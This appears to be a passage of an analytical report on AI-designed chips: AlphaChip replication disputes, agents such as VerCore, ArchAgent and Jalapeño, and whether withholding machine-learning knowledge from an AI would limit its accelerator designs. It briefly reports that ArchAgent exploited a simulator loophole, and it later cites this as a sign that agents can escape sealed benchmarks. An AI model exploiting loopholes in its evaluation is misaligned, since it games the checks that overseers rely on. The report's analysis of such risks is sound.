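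To check the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by estimated cost and again by each final measurement. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation between rankings was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing. Goldie and colleagues had already answered the same criticism of the first study by saying that indirect training targets often work despite weak correlations. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next word, which is only loosely tied to what their users want. That is a fair defence of training on a rough estimate, but it doesn't explain why simulated annealing, which uses the same estimate, usually produces layouts with less wire.

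The test on Google's own block is harder to dismiss because AlphaChip reached an estimated cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 that Google had published as a reference, which suggests that the San Diego team was running the code properly. Simulated annealing still used 14 per cent less wire than AlphaChip, and the Cadence tool used 21 per cent less. Google mentions production blocks with more than 500 macros in its addendum, so the team also joined four copies of the block into one design with 532 macros. AlphaChip took 189 hours on this design and used 14 per cent more wire than simulated annealing, which took ten hours.

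Pre-training mattered less than Goldie and colleagues had claimed, at least on small designs. On Ariane, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout in about the same time as a pre-trained one. On the 532-macro design, however, training failed without pre-training. Training was also generally erratic, and two runs with identical settings on the same machine could end differently.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the 2019 version of Cadence's commercial tool. On Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre process, the tool's layout had 13 per cent less wire than AlphaChip's. This advantage cannot come from copying AlphaChip, because the 2019 version predates Google's first publication.

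### What the secret blocks leave open

The updated assessment answers most of Goldie and colleagues' objections and makes a strong case that AlphaChip is not the best general-purpose tool for macro placement. It does not refute Google's results on TPUs, because no one outside Google has the TPU blocks and AlphaChip may do better on blocks similar to those it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the gates, because they wanted to test the method as published in *Nature*.

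Some of the missing evidence cannot be published. Licences for commercial tools generally forbid customers from publishing comparisons, so Google cannot release the details of its blind test. The San Diego team got permission to publish its Cadence scripts, but it had to disguise its 12-nanometre figures to protect the manufacturer's secrets. Google's public version of Ariane has no timing data, so nobody can use it to check speed or power.

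Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public tests itself. The magazine asked for such results but did not get them. The addendum contains one new experiment, on a block from the sixth-generation TPU. It addresses the suspicion that AlphaChip secretly benefits from a rough layout that other software makes beforehand. Without that rough layout, the total wire length was 0.8 per cent lower, so AlphaChip did not seem to need it. But a reader of the magazine's article objected that the block was small and sparse, so a bad layout was unlikely with any method. Cheng and colleagues, who had found a benefit of up to 10 per cent from the rough layout in their first study, found none with the newer code.

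As of November 2025, apparently no one outside Google had published a replication of the *Nature* results. Goldie and colleagues say that a second team within Google did reproduce them. An independent laboratory with access to TPU blocks under a confidentiality agreement could probably settle whether the results are reproducible.

### Better accelerators without knowledge of AI

The dispute over reinforcement learning matters little for the first premise. AlphaChip's developers are experts in machine learning, but AlphaChip itself receives only component sizes, connections, wiring limits and the type of manufacturing process. It treats a TPU's memory as just a rectangle, and the same method lays out general-purpose processors. If Google is right, a system that satisfies the machine learning exclusion has improved three generations of AI accelerator. If the critics are right, simulated annealing,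 which also uses no knowledge of AI, could have done the job better.

The dispute affects estimates of how much an AI system adds to the tools chip designers already have. On the public tests, AlphaChip adds nothing, because software sold since 2019 produces layouts with less wire. Google's internal results suggest that AlphaChip does add something on TPUs.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, who introduced the method in the 2020 preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, hoped for a "symbiotic relationship" in which AI and hardware improve each other. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of chip design.

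### What a few per cent of wire is worth

A signal has to charge the wire it travels along, so shorter wires save energy. But wires use only part of a chip's power, so total power falls by a smaller percentage than wire length does. Data from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, the Cadence layout had 30 per cent less wire than AlphaChip's and used 3 per cent less power. On MemPool Group in the 12-nanometre process, 14 per cent less wire went with 8 per cent less power. On Ariane in the 45-nanometre process, 19 per cent less wire went with 2 per cent more power. Each 1 per cent reduction in wire therefore corresponded to a power saving of between zero and about 0.6 per cent, and BlackParrot's 0.1 per cent is a reasonable middle value.

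Suppose an AI system finds layouts with 5 per cent less wire, close to the best result against human engineers in the *Nature* paper. Power would fall by 0.5 per cent in the middle case and 3 per cent in the high case, and FLOP per joule would rise about as much. The 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example performs about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The better layouts would add 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the middle case and nearly 9 × 10²⁴ in the high case. Both figures are generous, because they assume that every block on the chip improves equally and that the accelerators use all of the site's electricity for computing. In practice, memory chips and network equipment use some of that electricity, and better layouts would not reduce the amount they use.

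Even a 3 per cent gain is small next to the usual pace of progress. If compute per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, a 3 per cent gain equals about four weeks of hardware improvement. Based on the slope Ho and colleagues measured for Llama models, 3 per cent more training compute adds about 0.005 units of capability, or roughly three days of recent progress.

Shorter wires can also let a chip run faster. BlackParrot's slowest signal path would allow a clock about 6 per cent faster in the Cadence layout than in AlphaChip's. If the gain in speed is proportional to the reduction in wire, 5 per cent less wire would give about 1 per cent more speed, though the speed measurement varies a lot between runs.

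Faster chip layout may be more valuable than shorter wiring. If compute per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, hardware that arrives a month early provides about 3.4 per cent more compute per dollar over that month. Faster macro placement brings a chip forward only if the rest of the design team is waiting for it, and Google has not published figures on that. Mirhoseini and colleagues also expected that architects could try many more designs before settling on one if each layout took hours instead of months. A change of architecture can improve a chip far more than a better arrangement of its memories, but designers need to know what workload the chip will run to choose between architectures.

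## AI agents that design whole chips

AlphaChip arranges parts of a chip that engineers have already designed, while newer AI agents do much more of the design work. These agents are language models that operate software tools in a loop. They write the chip's logic in Verilog, run the EDA tools, read the reports and revise the design until it passes its tests. Agents have designed a complete small processor and at least two AI accelerators this way, although none of the three had been sent to a fab when its developers announced it. AI also did part of the design work on OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator that has been fabricated. These agents are mostly general language models, whose training text includes machine learning, so they are only indirect evidence of what a domain-restricted system could do.

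### From a 219-word specification to a layout file

The most detailed account of such a loop comes from Verkor, a chip design start-up. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the company's agent built a processor named VerCore in 12 hours. The agent worked from a 219-word specification for a processor with the basic RISC-V instruction set (an open standard) plus multiplication. The processor had to work in five stages, like an assembly line, with up to five instructions in progress at once. The specification also included targets that software could measure, including a clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Verkor gave the agent manuals, open-source layout tools and Spike, which simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves.

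The agent drafted a design and reviewed it before writing any Verilog. In one review, it traced multiplication instructions through the processor cycle by cycle and listed two major concerns. It then wrote each module with a test and revised the module until it passed.

Next, the agent ran whole programs on both the simulated processor and Spike and compared the results. In one program, the third value the processor stored should have been 3224 (in hexadecimal) in register 2, but it was 300C in register 5. The agent turned the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table, searched it with Python, and found that VerCore was executing an instruction it should have discarded after a jump. A processor like this fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so when the current one is a jump, it must discard what it has just fetched. The agent traced the fault to the discard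 logic, changed it and repeated the test.

Once every program gave the right results, the agent ran the layout tools and read their timing reports, which list the signal paths that are too slow for the intended clock. It rewrote the Verilog to shorten those paths and made a new layout. It also laid out several variants, some in which a jump wasted one clock cycle and some in which it wasted two, and found that the faster kind was feasible. The agent's final output was a GDSII file, the standard format for a finished chip layout. It could have continued indefinitely, but Verkor stopped it after it had used a certain amount of computation.

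VerCore reached 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target, and its benchmark score was similar to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor had tested the design only in simulation. The layout uses an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre process, so a manufacturer would need a new layout for its own process.

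The specification was the main human contribution. Without its limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, similarly says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that a model may produce anything if nobody formally defines what "best" means. The agent also made basic errors. Verilog describes circuits whose parts all operate at once, but the agent sometimes treated it as a program that runs line by line, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the chip faster. Timing reports eventually led it to correct such mistakes, but this took extra time and computation. Krishna and colleagues expect that experienced architects will still have to guide such agents. They also predict that teams using these agents could finish the most complex chips in three to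 six months instead of 18 to 36, but this forecast comes from the company that makes the agent, and VerCore is far simpler than those chips.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that extended a simple processor and used measurements from real hardware to guide further changes. The hardware was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so they can test a design without a fab. The recorded work includes 115 simulations but only four runs on the physical board. A person set the goals at each stage, suggested major changes such as executing several instructions at once, and decided when to stop.

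### Better parts for existing designs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a narrower role but has changed a real accelerator. Gemini language models propose many versions of a program, automatic tests score them, and the next round builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the Verilog for a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, removing bits the circuit did not need. After the change passed verification, Google included it in an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind (2026) later quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who called what seems to be the same circuit counterintuitive and efficient and confirmed that it went into the silicon. The original announcement gives no figure for the area or power saved. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, so the saving may well be small.

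*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google, applies AlphaEvolve to an earlier stage of design, using it to develop cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and a replacement policy determines which data to discard when the cache is full. Good policies keep the data that the processor will need again soon. The system wrote new policies in C++ and tested them in a simulator, which measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

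In two days, ArchAgent found a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3 per cent on recorded workloads from Google's data centres. On SPEC 2006, an older, heavily studied set of test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent. That gain is small, but new policies in this field typically win by only 1 to 3 per cent. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent worked three to five times faster than the people who developed the earlier policies.

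The researchers gave ArchAgent research papers, earlier policies and the code of the best existing policy as a starting point. The models sometimes exceeded the memory limits or proposed hardware that would be impractical to build, so the researchers checked the final candidates by hand. ArchAgent also found and exploited a loophole in the simulator, whose developers had assumed that users would act in good faith. The researchers describe the two-day search as free of human intervention, but one of them, Sagar Karandikar, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance". The two statements are compatible because the guidance went into setting up the search.

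These policies exist only in simulation, and the tests used general-purpose processors, so the results give little evidence of how much ArchAgent could improve an accelerator. A follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), covers prefetching, which loads data before the processor asks for it.

### Two accelerators without silicon

Verkor rebuilt its agent's software around language models released in April 2026, then gave the agent a harder task. It had to design hardware for TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it is working on. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the company reports that the agent took about 80 hours to produce an accelerator, VerTQ, from the TurboQuant paper, existing software for the method and roughly a page of instructions. The agent chose the architecture, wrote and tested the logic, and made a layout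 with 5,129 arithmetic units for a large FPGA.

Verkor simulated all 36 layers of a small language model, but it had too few servers to test contexts longer than 64 tokens, and real conversations are often thousands of tokens long. The agent did catch at least one serious design error, a circuit for calculating exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced the circuit's formula with a more precise one. Krishna and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people need to review the agent's work.

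Architect Labs made a larger claim in August 2026 for an accelerator named Redwood. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, two architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then generated and verified the logic and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models with more than a billion parameters, but only on an FPGA. The company claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. That figure compares the projected performance of a Samsung-made Redwood chip with that of a product already on sale. An FPGA can show that the logic works, but it can't confirm how much power a finished chip would use.

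### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is an accelerator for inference, or running finished models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design it for training new ones. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with Broadcom, which helped turn the design into silicon, and Celestica, which contributed board and rack expertise. People were responsible for the architecture, while OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design and optimisation.

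OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the manufacturer. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company attributes this pace to AI, which it says helped the team try out implementations and shortened the cycle of design, measurement and verification. The project took longer if earlier work is included. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the nine months began with the first logic description and that OpenAI had an architectural concept in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

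A custom chip usually takes 18 months to two years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware, which suggests this one was also faster because Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues accept that AI helped, but also mention heavy spending and an unusually strong team. No one has designed the same chip without AI, so it is unknown how many months AI saved. Those months could be valuable, because at the usual pace of hardware progress, a chip that arrives nine months early provides about 36 per cent more compute per dollar over that period.

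OpenAI presented more specific circuit results at the Hot Chips conference in August. Its team used an internal AI model with XLS, a hardware description language. Tom's Hardware reports that, compared with human baselines, the AI-assisted designs improved a multiplier for 16-bit numbers by 56 per cent, a block that multiplies and sums 4-bit numbers by 21 per cent, and a 32-bit accumulator by 10 per cent. OpenAI described these gains as improvements in power, performance and area without separating the three, so it is unclear what the 56 per cent measures. Shan and colleagues add that the company did not specify the exact manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions. The area figures are easier to interpret. Matrix units became 10 per cent smaller and vector units 8 per cent smaller. If, for illustration, matrix units filled a third of the chip, their reduction would free about 3 per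 cent of its area.

In OpenAI's tests on three public language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider the comparison with Blackwell unfair because Jalapeño has newer memory, but they also find that Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Nvidia's newer Rubin system did in early results. Most of this advantage probably comes from the newer memory and the human-designed architecture, which keeps data close to the arithmetic units.

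OpenAI also used AI to write kernels, the low-level programs that perform a model's calculations on the chip. For some parts of one model, these ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. A machine learning exclusion would probably rule out this work, because it requires knowledge of how language models operate. The exclusion might therefore block some of the larger gains from AI assistance without affecting the circuit improvements.

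Test chips have already run one of OpenAI's coding models, and the company plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026. AI has thus helped design hardware that runs later AI, although people directed the project throughout.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants AI to take over most of this process. It says it aims to create a feedback loop in which AI designs chips used to train more capable AI, which then designs better chips (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025).

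The company has shown much less than it has promised. It raised $35 million at its launch and $300 million later, at a valuation of $4 billion. In October 2026, Infobae reported the founders' claim that their system optimises an entire chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks, and sometimes produces wavy layouts. Goldie described a future in which designing a new chip takes a week. The company announced no new manufacturing contracts or dates for mass production, and the founders promised more details of the wavy layouts later. Its strongest evidence so far is AlphaChip's record at Google, which critics dispute.

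### What a narrower education would leave

A developer could give most of these tasks to a system under the machine learning exclusion, because designing a RISC-V processor, a cache policy or a multiplier doesn't require knowing how a neural network learns. But the models that did the work had no such restriction. AlphaEvolve, for instance, also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These cases show that a general model can help design hardware, but not how well it would do if its developers had removed machine learning from its training data.

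The VerCore agent relied on Python to find bugs, on English to understand manuals, and on familiarity with standard circuit techniques. Krishna and colleagues suspect that it had trouble with Verilog because its training data contained so much ordinary software. A training set with more hardware code might therefore improve the agent, even if it contained nothing about AI. Removing all programming from the training set would probably make the agent much worse, because it designs and tests chips by writing code.

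Some engineers have suggested that the agent had an easier job because its underlying models had seen public RISC-V designs during training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious". VerTQ is harder to explain by copying, since they know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant. Even if the agent did copy, that would do little to reassure a developer who relies on the exclusion, because designs for ordinary processors contain no machine learning and a filter would leave them in the training data.

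Language models specialised in hardware code often start as general models, even though they look closer to a domain-restricted system. Kundu mentions DAVE, a 2020 system made by further training OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-2 on Verilog. Nvidia built ChipNeMo on Meta's Llama 2 models, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia trains specialised models on its own chip designs and engineering documents. VeriReason, which *EvolVE* (2026) cites, trains a model by reinforcement learning, using feedback from tests of the Verilog it writes. This extra training adds hardware skill to a model that already has broad general training, so it cannot show how much skill would remain without that general training.

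A direct test would give the same chip specifications to two models of the same size, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without machine learning. None of the systems described here provides that comparison. In the closest experiment, researchers filtered out text that discusses AI and found little loss on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks are a poor guide to chip-design ability.

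The exclusion would probably do little harm to ordinary circuit design, which depends on logic, electronics and programming. Its effect on accelerator design is harder to predict. Verkor's agent worked from a paper about compressing data in language models, and Jalapeño's architects drew on OpenAI's detailed knowledge of its own models.

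## Whether designing an AI accelerator requires knowledge of machine learning

Engineers can make most of the decisions behind an AI accelerator without knowing what a neural network is, but the few exceptions are valuable. According to Nvidia, most of the improvement in its AI chips between 2012 and 2023 came from choices that depend on the workload. A machine learning exclusion would make it hard for a restricted system to come up with those choices, but people could write them into a specification that never mentions AI.

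### What each decision requires

| Design decision | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Transistors, wiring, clocking | Physics and electronics |
| Memory size and bandwidth, number and shape of arithmetic units | Which operations the workload contains, how large and frequent they are, and how much data they move |
| Number formats, sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | How much error the workload can tolerate |

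A faster transistor helps a chip whatever program it runs, but the best way to split silicon between memory and arithmetic depends on the program. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture in Singapore, that designers of even a general-purpose GPU have to fix the ratios of memory bandwidth to arithmetic. To choose those ratios, a designer needs to know that a program multiplies by a certain large matrix a million times a second, but not where the numbers in the matrix came from.

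Someone has to find out by experiment whether a neural network can use 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, because you can't tell from a list of its operations how small errors in every number will affect the final answer. The list is enough to justify building a matrix unit, but designing the unit for low-precision numbers requires knowing that they are good enough.

### When memory sets the limit

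A simple formula called the roofline model shows how far a designer can get with workload statistics alone. A chip cannot calculate faster than its arithmetic units run, or faster than its memory supplies them with data. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* writes this as the smaller of two limits:

attainable rate = min(operational intensity × memory bandwidth, peak rate)

Operational intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Google's TPU-v3 peaks at 123 trillion FLOP per second and moves 900 gigabytes per second, according to *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021). A program therefore needs an operational intensity of at least 137 FLOP per byte to keep the TPU-v3's arithmetic units busy. On Nvidia's A100, it needs at least 208.

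Suppose a TPU-v3 multiplies some rows of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with each number taking two bytes. Each row takes 2 × 4,096², or about 33.6 million, FLOP. The chip moves 33.6 megabytes to read the matrix once, plus 16 kilobytes for each row's input and output.

| Rows | FLOP per byte | Time to move data (µs) | Time for arithmetic (µs) | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
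| 1 | 1 | 37 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 147 | 137 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 512 | 410 | 47 | 140 | 100% |

With one row, memory bandwidth limits the speed, so doubling it would halve the time, while doubling the number of arithmetic units would save no time. With 512 rows, arithmetic is the limit, and only more arithmetic units would reduce the time. Real programs run somewhat slower than in the model, where the chip moves data and calculates at the same time without ever waiting.

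Language models put both kinds of load on a chip. A model reads all the words of a prompt together, which gives the chip many rows to work on. It writes its answer one token at a time, so each user contributes only one row per step. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model calculates that a TPU v5e with full memory needs 19 milliseconds per step just to read its 16 gigabytes. A designer who had never heard of language models could tell from the row counts when to add memory bandwidth and when to add arithmetic units.

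### Arithmetic in a grid

According to Dally's (2023) Hot Chips conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules of energy, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Designers therefore try to make accelerators use each number many times per fetch, which Google's TPUs do with a systolic array.

A systolic array is a grid of small cells, each holding one number from the matrix (a weight). Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from the cell above, and sends the new sum to the cell below.

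Suppose the top two cells hold 1 and 2, the bottom two hold 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 and 6. At the first tick, 5 enters the top left cell, which sends 5 × 1 = 5 down. At the second tick, 6 enters the bottom left cell, which outputs 5 + 6 × 3 = 23, while 5 moves to the top right cell, which sends 5 × 2 = 10 down. At the third tick, 6 moves to the bottom right cell, which outputs 10 + 6 × 4 = 34. 23 and 34 are the product of the row and the matrix, and the chip fetched each input only once.

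A full array of 128 × 128 cells performs 16,384 multiplications per tick while taking in only 128 new inputs, but it reaches that rate only when the operation fills the grid. EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, relies on small 3 × 3 filters that fill at most 9 of the array's 128 rows. Zhang and colleagues found that these filters accounted for 5 per cent of the network's FLOP and 65 per cent of its running time on a TPU-v3. A smaller array leaves fewer cells idle when running these filters, but a larger one uses less area and power per FLOP when it is full. To choose between them, the designer again needs to know only the sizes and frequencies of the operations.

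### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In the 2023 talk, Dally compared the peak speed of Nvidia's best chips for running neural networks over about a decade. It rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

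Number formats matter so much because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits. Complex instructions save energy by performing more operations for each instruction fetched and decoded. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiply-and-add takes 1.5. Nvidia's first matrix instruction performed 128 operations for the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

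Only the manufacturing process owes nothing to the workload. The table shows how much of the gain would be open to a designer who knew progressively more:

| What the designer knows | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the workload | 2.5× | 10% |
| It is mostly matrix multiplication | 31× | 41% |
| 8-bit numbers are accurate enough | 500× | 86% |
| Half the weights can be zero | 1,000× | 100% |

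The factors depend on one another, so the gain can be divided among them in other ways. The Next Platform credited precision with 4× and architecture with 100×, but it also left about 2.5× for process and clock speed. In the Singapore lecture, Dally extended the comparison to the newer Blackwell chips, which brought the gain to 5,000-fold over 12 years. Number formats contributed 32×, the process 3×, sparsity 2× and joining two pieces of silicon in one package another 2×, which leaves about 13× for complex instructions. The process and the packaging together give 6×, or 16 per cent a year, and nearly two-fifths of that growth rate comes from using more silicon.

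These figures measure what is lost if the designer knows nothing about the workload, an unusually strict condition. Matrix multiplication is also common in physics and engineering, and Dally calls matrix instructions "fairly fundamental". A system restricted to the physical sciences might well propose them unprompted, and would then belong in the second row of the table.

A designer without knowledge of machine learning would be less likely to propose the four-bit number formats used in AI accelerators. A four-bit whole number can misstate a small value by a third, which engineers who simulate bridges or molecules could not accept. Dally says scientific computing needed 64-bit numbers and graphics needed 32-bit ones. Neural networks can use four bits partly because most of their weights are close to zero. Nvidia's chips can cut off the rare large values and use the 16 available levels for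 the more common values near zero. According to Dally, this alone makes four bits nearly as accurate as six. The chips also store a separate scale factor for every 16 numbers.

Sparsity goes further, because it changes the network to suit the chip. Developers set two of every four weights to zero, then retrain the network so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip skips the zeros and does the work in half the time. A designer who assumed the network could not be changed would miss this speedup.

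The labour of designing a chip is distributed differently from the gains. Dally said that an engineer could write the Verilog for an accelerator's specialised core in an afternoon. The memory system, the on-chip network and the programmable parts around the core are much harder to design, and a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years in all. A restricted system could take over much of that work without contributing any ideas about neural networks, and the new formats would then reach the market sooner.

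### Designs found from a score

Zhang and colleagues at Google, including Goldie and Mirhoseini of AlphaChip, built a design search called FAST that shows how little an optimiser has to know. It works in repeated trials:

1. Vizier, Google's general-purpose optimiser, chooses values for 16 hardware parameters, such as the width of the systolic arrays and the size of the memories.
2. A simulator works out how a given neural network would run on that chip.
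3. Another program decides which intermediate results to keep on the chip, so that they don't have to travel to main memory and back. Engineers call this fusion.
4. The simulator reports the running time and power, and Vizier uses the score to choose its next design.

Each search ran 5,000 trials, while the hardware parameters alone allow about 10¹³ combinations. Vizier takes in and returns only numbers, and would work the same way if the parameters described something unrelated to chips.

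For EfficientNet-B7, the search replaced the TPU-v3's 128-wide arrays with 32-wide ones and increased the main on-chip memory from 32 to 128 megabytes. The resulting design did 3.9 times as much work per watt of rated power as a TPU-v3 simulated on the same manufacturing process. Across all the networks tested, designs for a single network averaged 3.7 times the TPU-v3's performance per watt, and one design for five networks averaged 2.4 times. In simulation, choosing better sizes for existing components gained about as much as Dally attributes to a decade of better manufacturing.

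The comparison somewhat overstates FAST's advantage. Nobody built the chips, and they only run trained models, while a TPU-v3 can also train models alongside thousands of other chips. Vizier did not need to understand neural networks because people who did had chosen the options it searched. Zhang and colleagues first studied why the networks ran slowly, then gave the search the options needed to fix it. When they switched fusion off, the EfficientNet-B7 design lost 55 per cent of its performance per watt.

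*Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) describes PRIME, a method that searches without even a simulator. PRIME trains a neural network to predict running times, using a file of at most 8,000 working designs and their running times, along with designs that failed. Kumar and colleagues deliberately kept only the worst of the working designs they had sampled. An optimiser then looks for the design with the best predicted running time.

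The optimiser could find designs that perform well only in the predictor's estimates. PRIME therefore trains the predictor to be pessimistic. The training penalises errors on tested designs and favours long predicted running times for designs that failed and for untested designs that look suspiciously good.

PRIME's designs ran nine neural networks 1.54 times as fast on average as those from the best method that used a simulator. Two speech-recognition networks account for nearly all of this advantage, and the average gain on the other seven was only about 4 per cent. Even so, using only a file of poor designs, PRIME matched a search that could test new designs, and it cut simulation time by 93 per cent.

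Kumar and colleagues also used PRIME to design chips for networks that were not in its training data. PRIME received only a short description of each network: the number of operations of three types, the size of the parameters and instructions, and the total number of calculations. These figures can indicate what hardware a network needs. U-Net, which divides images into regions, performs about 3,700 calculations per byte of parameters, while one of the speech networks performs about two. The roofline model suggests that U-Net mainly needs arithmetic capacity and the speech network mainly needs memory bandwidth.

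PRIME's designs for unseen networks outperformed those from the simulator-based search by a factor of 1.26 on average. But the large gains came in tests where the file already covered a network almost identical to the speech network, with 18 layers of the same type instead of 19. In the two tests without such a network, the methods performed about equally. Like FAST, PRIME only chooses the sizes in a template that accelerator experts designed.

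### A specification with no labels

People who know machine learning could use a restricted system in the same way. They might ask it to design a chip that multiplies 8-bit matrices of certain sizes at a certain rate, using the least energy on a given area of silicon. The request contains no machine learning, but it gives the designer the knowledge in the third row of the table, where a 500-fold gain out of the possible thousandfold is available. The system would deserve only part of the credit, for a better or quicker design, because the people who specified "8-bit" supplied the most valuable idea.

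The next number format would also have to come from people, unless they built a sealed benchmark that measured accuracy as well as energy. The system could then submit a four-bit design, receive a lower accuracy score, and add scale factors to recover the accuracy, without any information about what the benchmark was running. Finding sparsity this way would take more computation, because the benchmark would have to retrain the network for every trial.

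Neither method keeps the purpose of the chip entirely secret. Matrix sizes alone reveal little, since many engineering programs multiply large matrices. Low precision is the most valuable part of the specification and also reveals the most, because ordinary scientific computing can't use it. Repeated layers of the same size, fixed matrices and a circuit for exponentials would narrow the possibilities further.

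The specification for a training chip would reveal more about machine learning than the specification for a chip that only runs finished models. In training, the chip multiplies by a matrix in the forward pass and by the same matrix, with rows and columns swapped, in the backward pass. It then uses the results to adjust the matrix. The specification would therefore describe the central algorithm of machine learning, even without naming it, and anyone who knows calculus could recognise it as a procedure for reducing an error step by step.

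A sealed benchmark reveals information more slowly, and its owners can limit the total. If each of FAST's 5,000 trials returned a time and a power figure to three digits, the whole search would disclose at most about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That could describe the layers of a network but could not hold billions of trained weights. A benchmark that returned only "better" or "worse" would disclose at most 625 bytes. These limits fail if the system finds a way to see inside the benchmark. ArchAgent found a loophole in its simulator, which shows that design agents do find such gaps.

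Owners could also obscure the specification by mixing several workloads, and FAST suggests that this would reduce performance per watt only a little. On its set of five networks, a separate design for each network averaged 2.8 times the TPU-v3's performance per watt, while a single design shared by all five averaged 2.4 times, about 14 per cent less.

A capable system could probably infer from a detailed specification that the chip was for fitting a very large mathematical function to data. It might also rediscover the basic method without much difficulty. Dally points out that the algorithms behind AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current boom, were all available in the 1980s, but researchers lacked computing power. A restricted system would still know the calculus, statistics and optimisation that those algorithms rest on.

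Knowing that neural networks exist is far from being able to improve them. Later advances, such as the more economical designs of the Chinese company DeepSeek, built on years of experiments with real models and data. A restricted system that only fills in chip specifications cannot run such experiments. None of these studies tested whether a model without knowledge of machine learning would recognise an accelerator's purpose, and a developer relying on the exclusion would need to find out.

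### Designing chips and algorithms together

Some researchers think it is becoming untenable to design hardware separately from models. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) set a goal of making AI a thousand times more efficient within ten years, and argue that only joint design of models and hardware can achieve it. The paper's 30 authors include Mirhoseini and researchers from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. They complain that AI changes within months while hardware takes years to develop, so chip designers have to guess at workloads that don't yet exist. If they are right, a designer who cannot discuss neural networks will fall further behind over time.

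Dally's breakdown supports them, since the small number formats and sparsity both depended on designing the chip and network together. But *AI+HW 2035* is a research agenda, and Chen and colleagues concede that joint design is still "far from mainstream". Much of their hardware programme is also physical science, such as stacking memory on top of processors, performing calculations inside the memory and replacing electrical links with light. These ideas aim to reduce the energy used to move data, which is high regardless of what the data represent.

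Close tailoring is also risky. Dally warned in the Singapore lecture against building a particular algorithm into a chip, because a new model can make the chip obsolete. DeepSeek's V3, for example, used a different way of calculating attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. When future models are uncertain, the safest accelerator is a flexible one that multiplies matrices well, and designing one takes less knowledge of machine learning.

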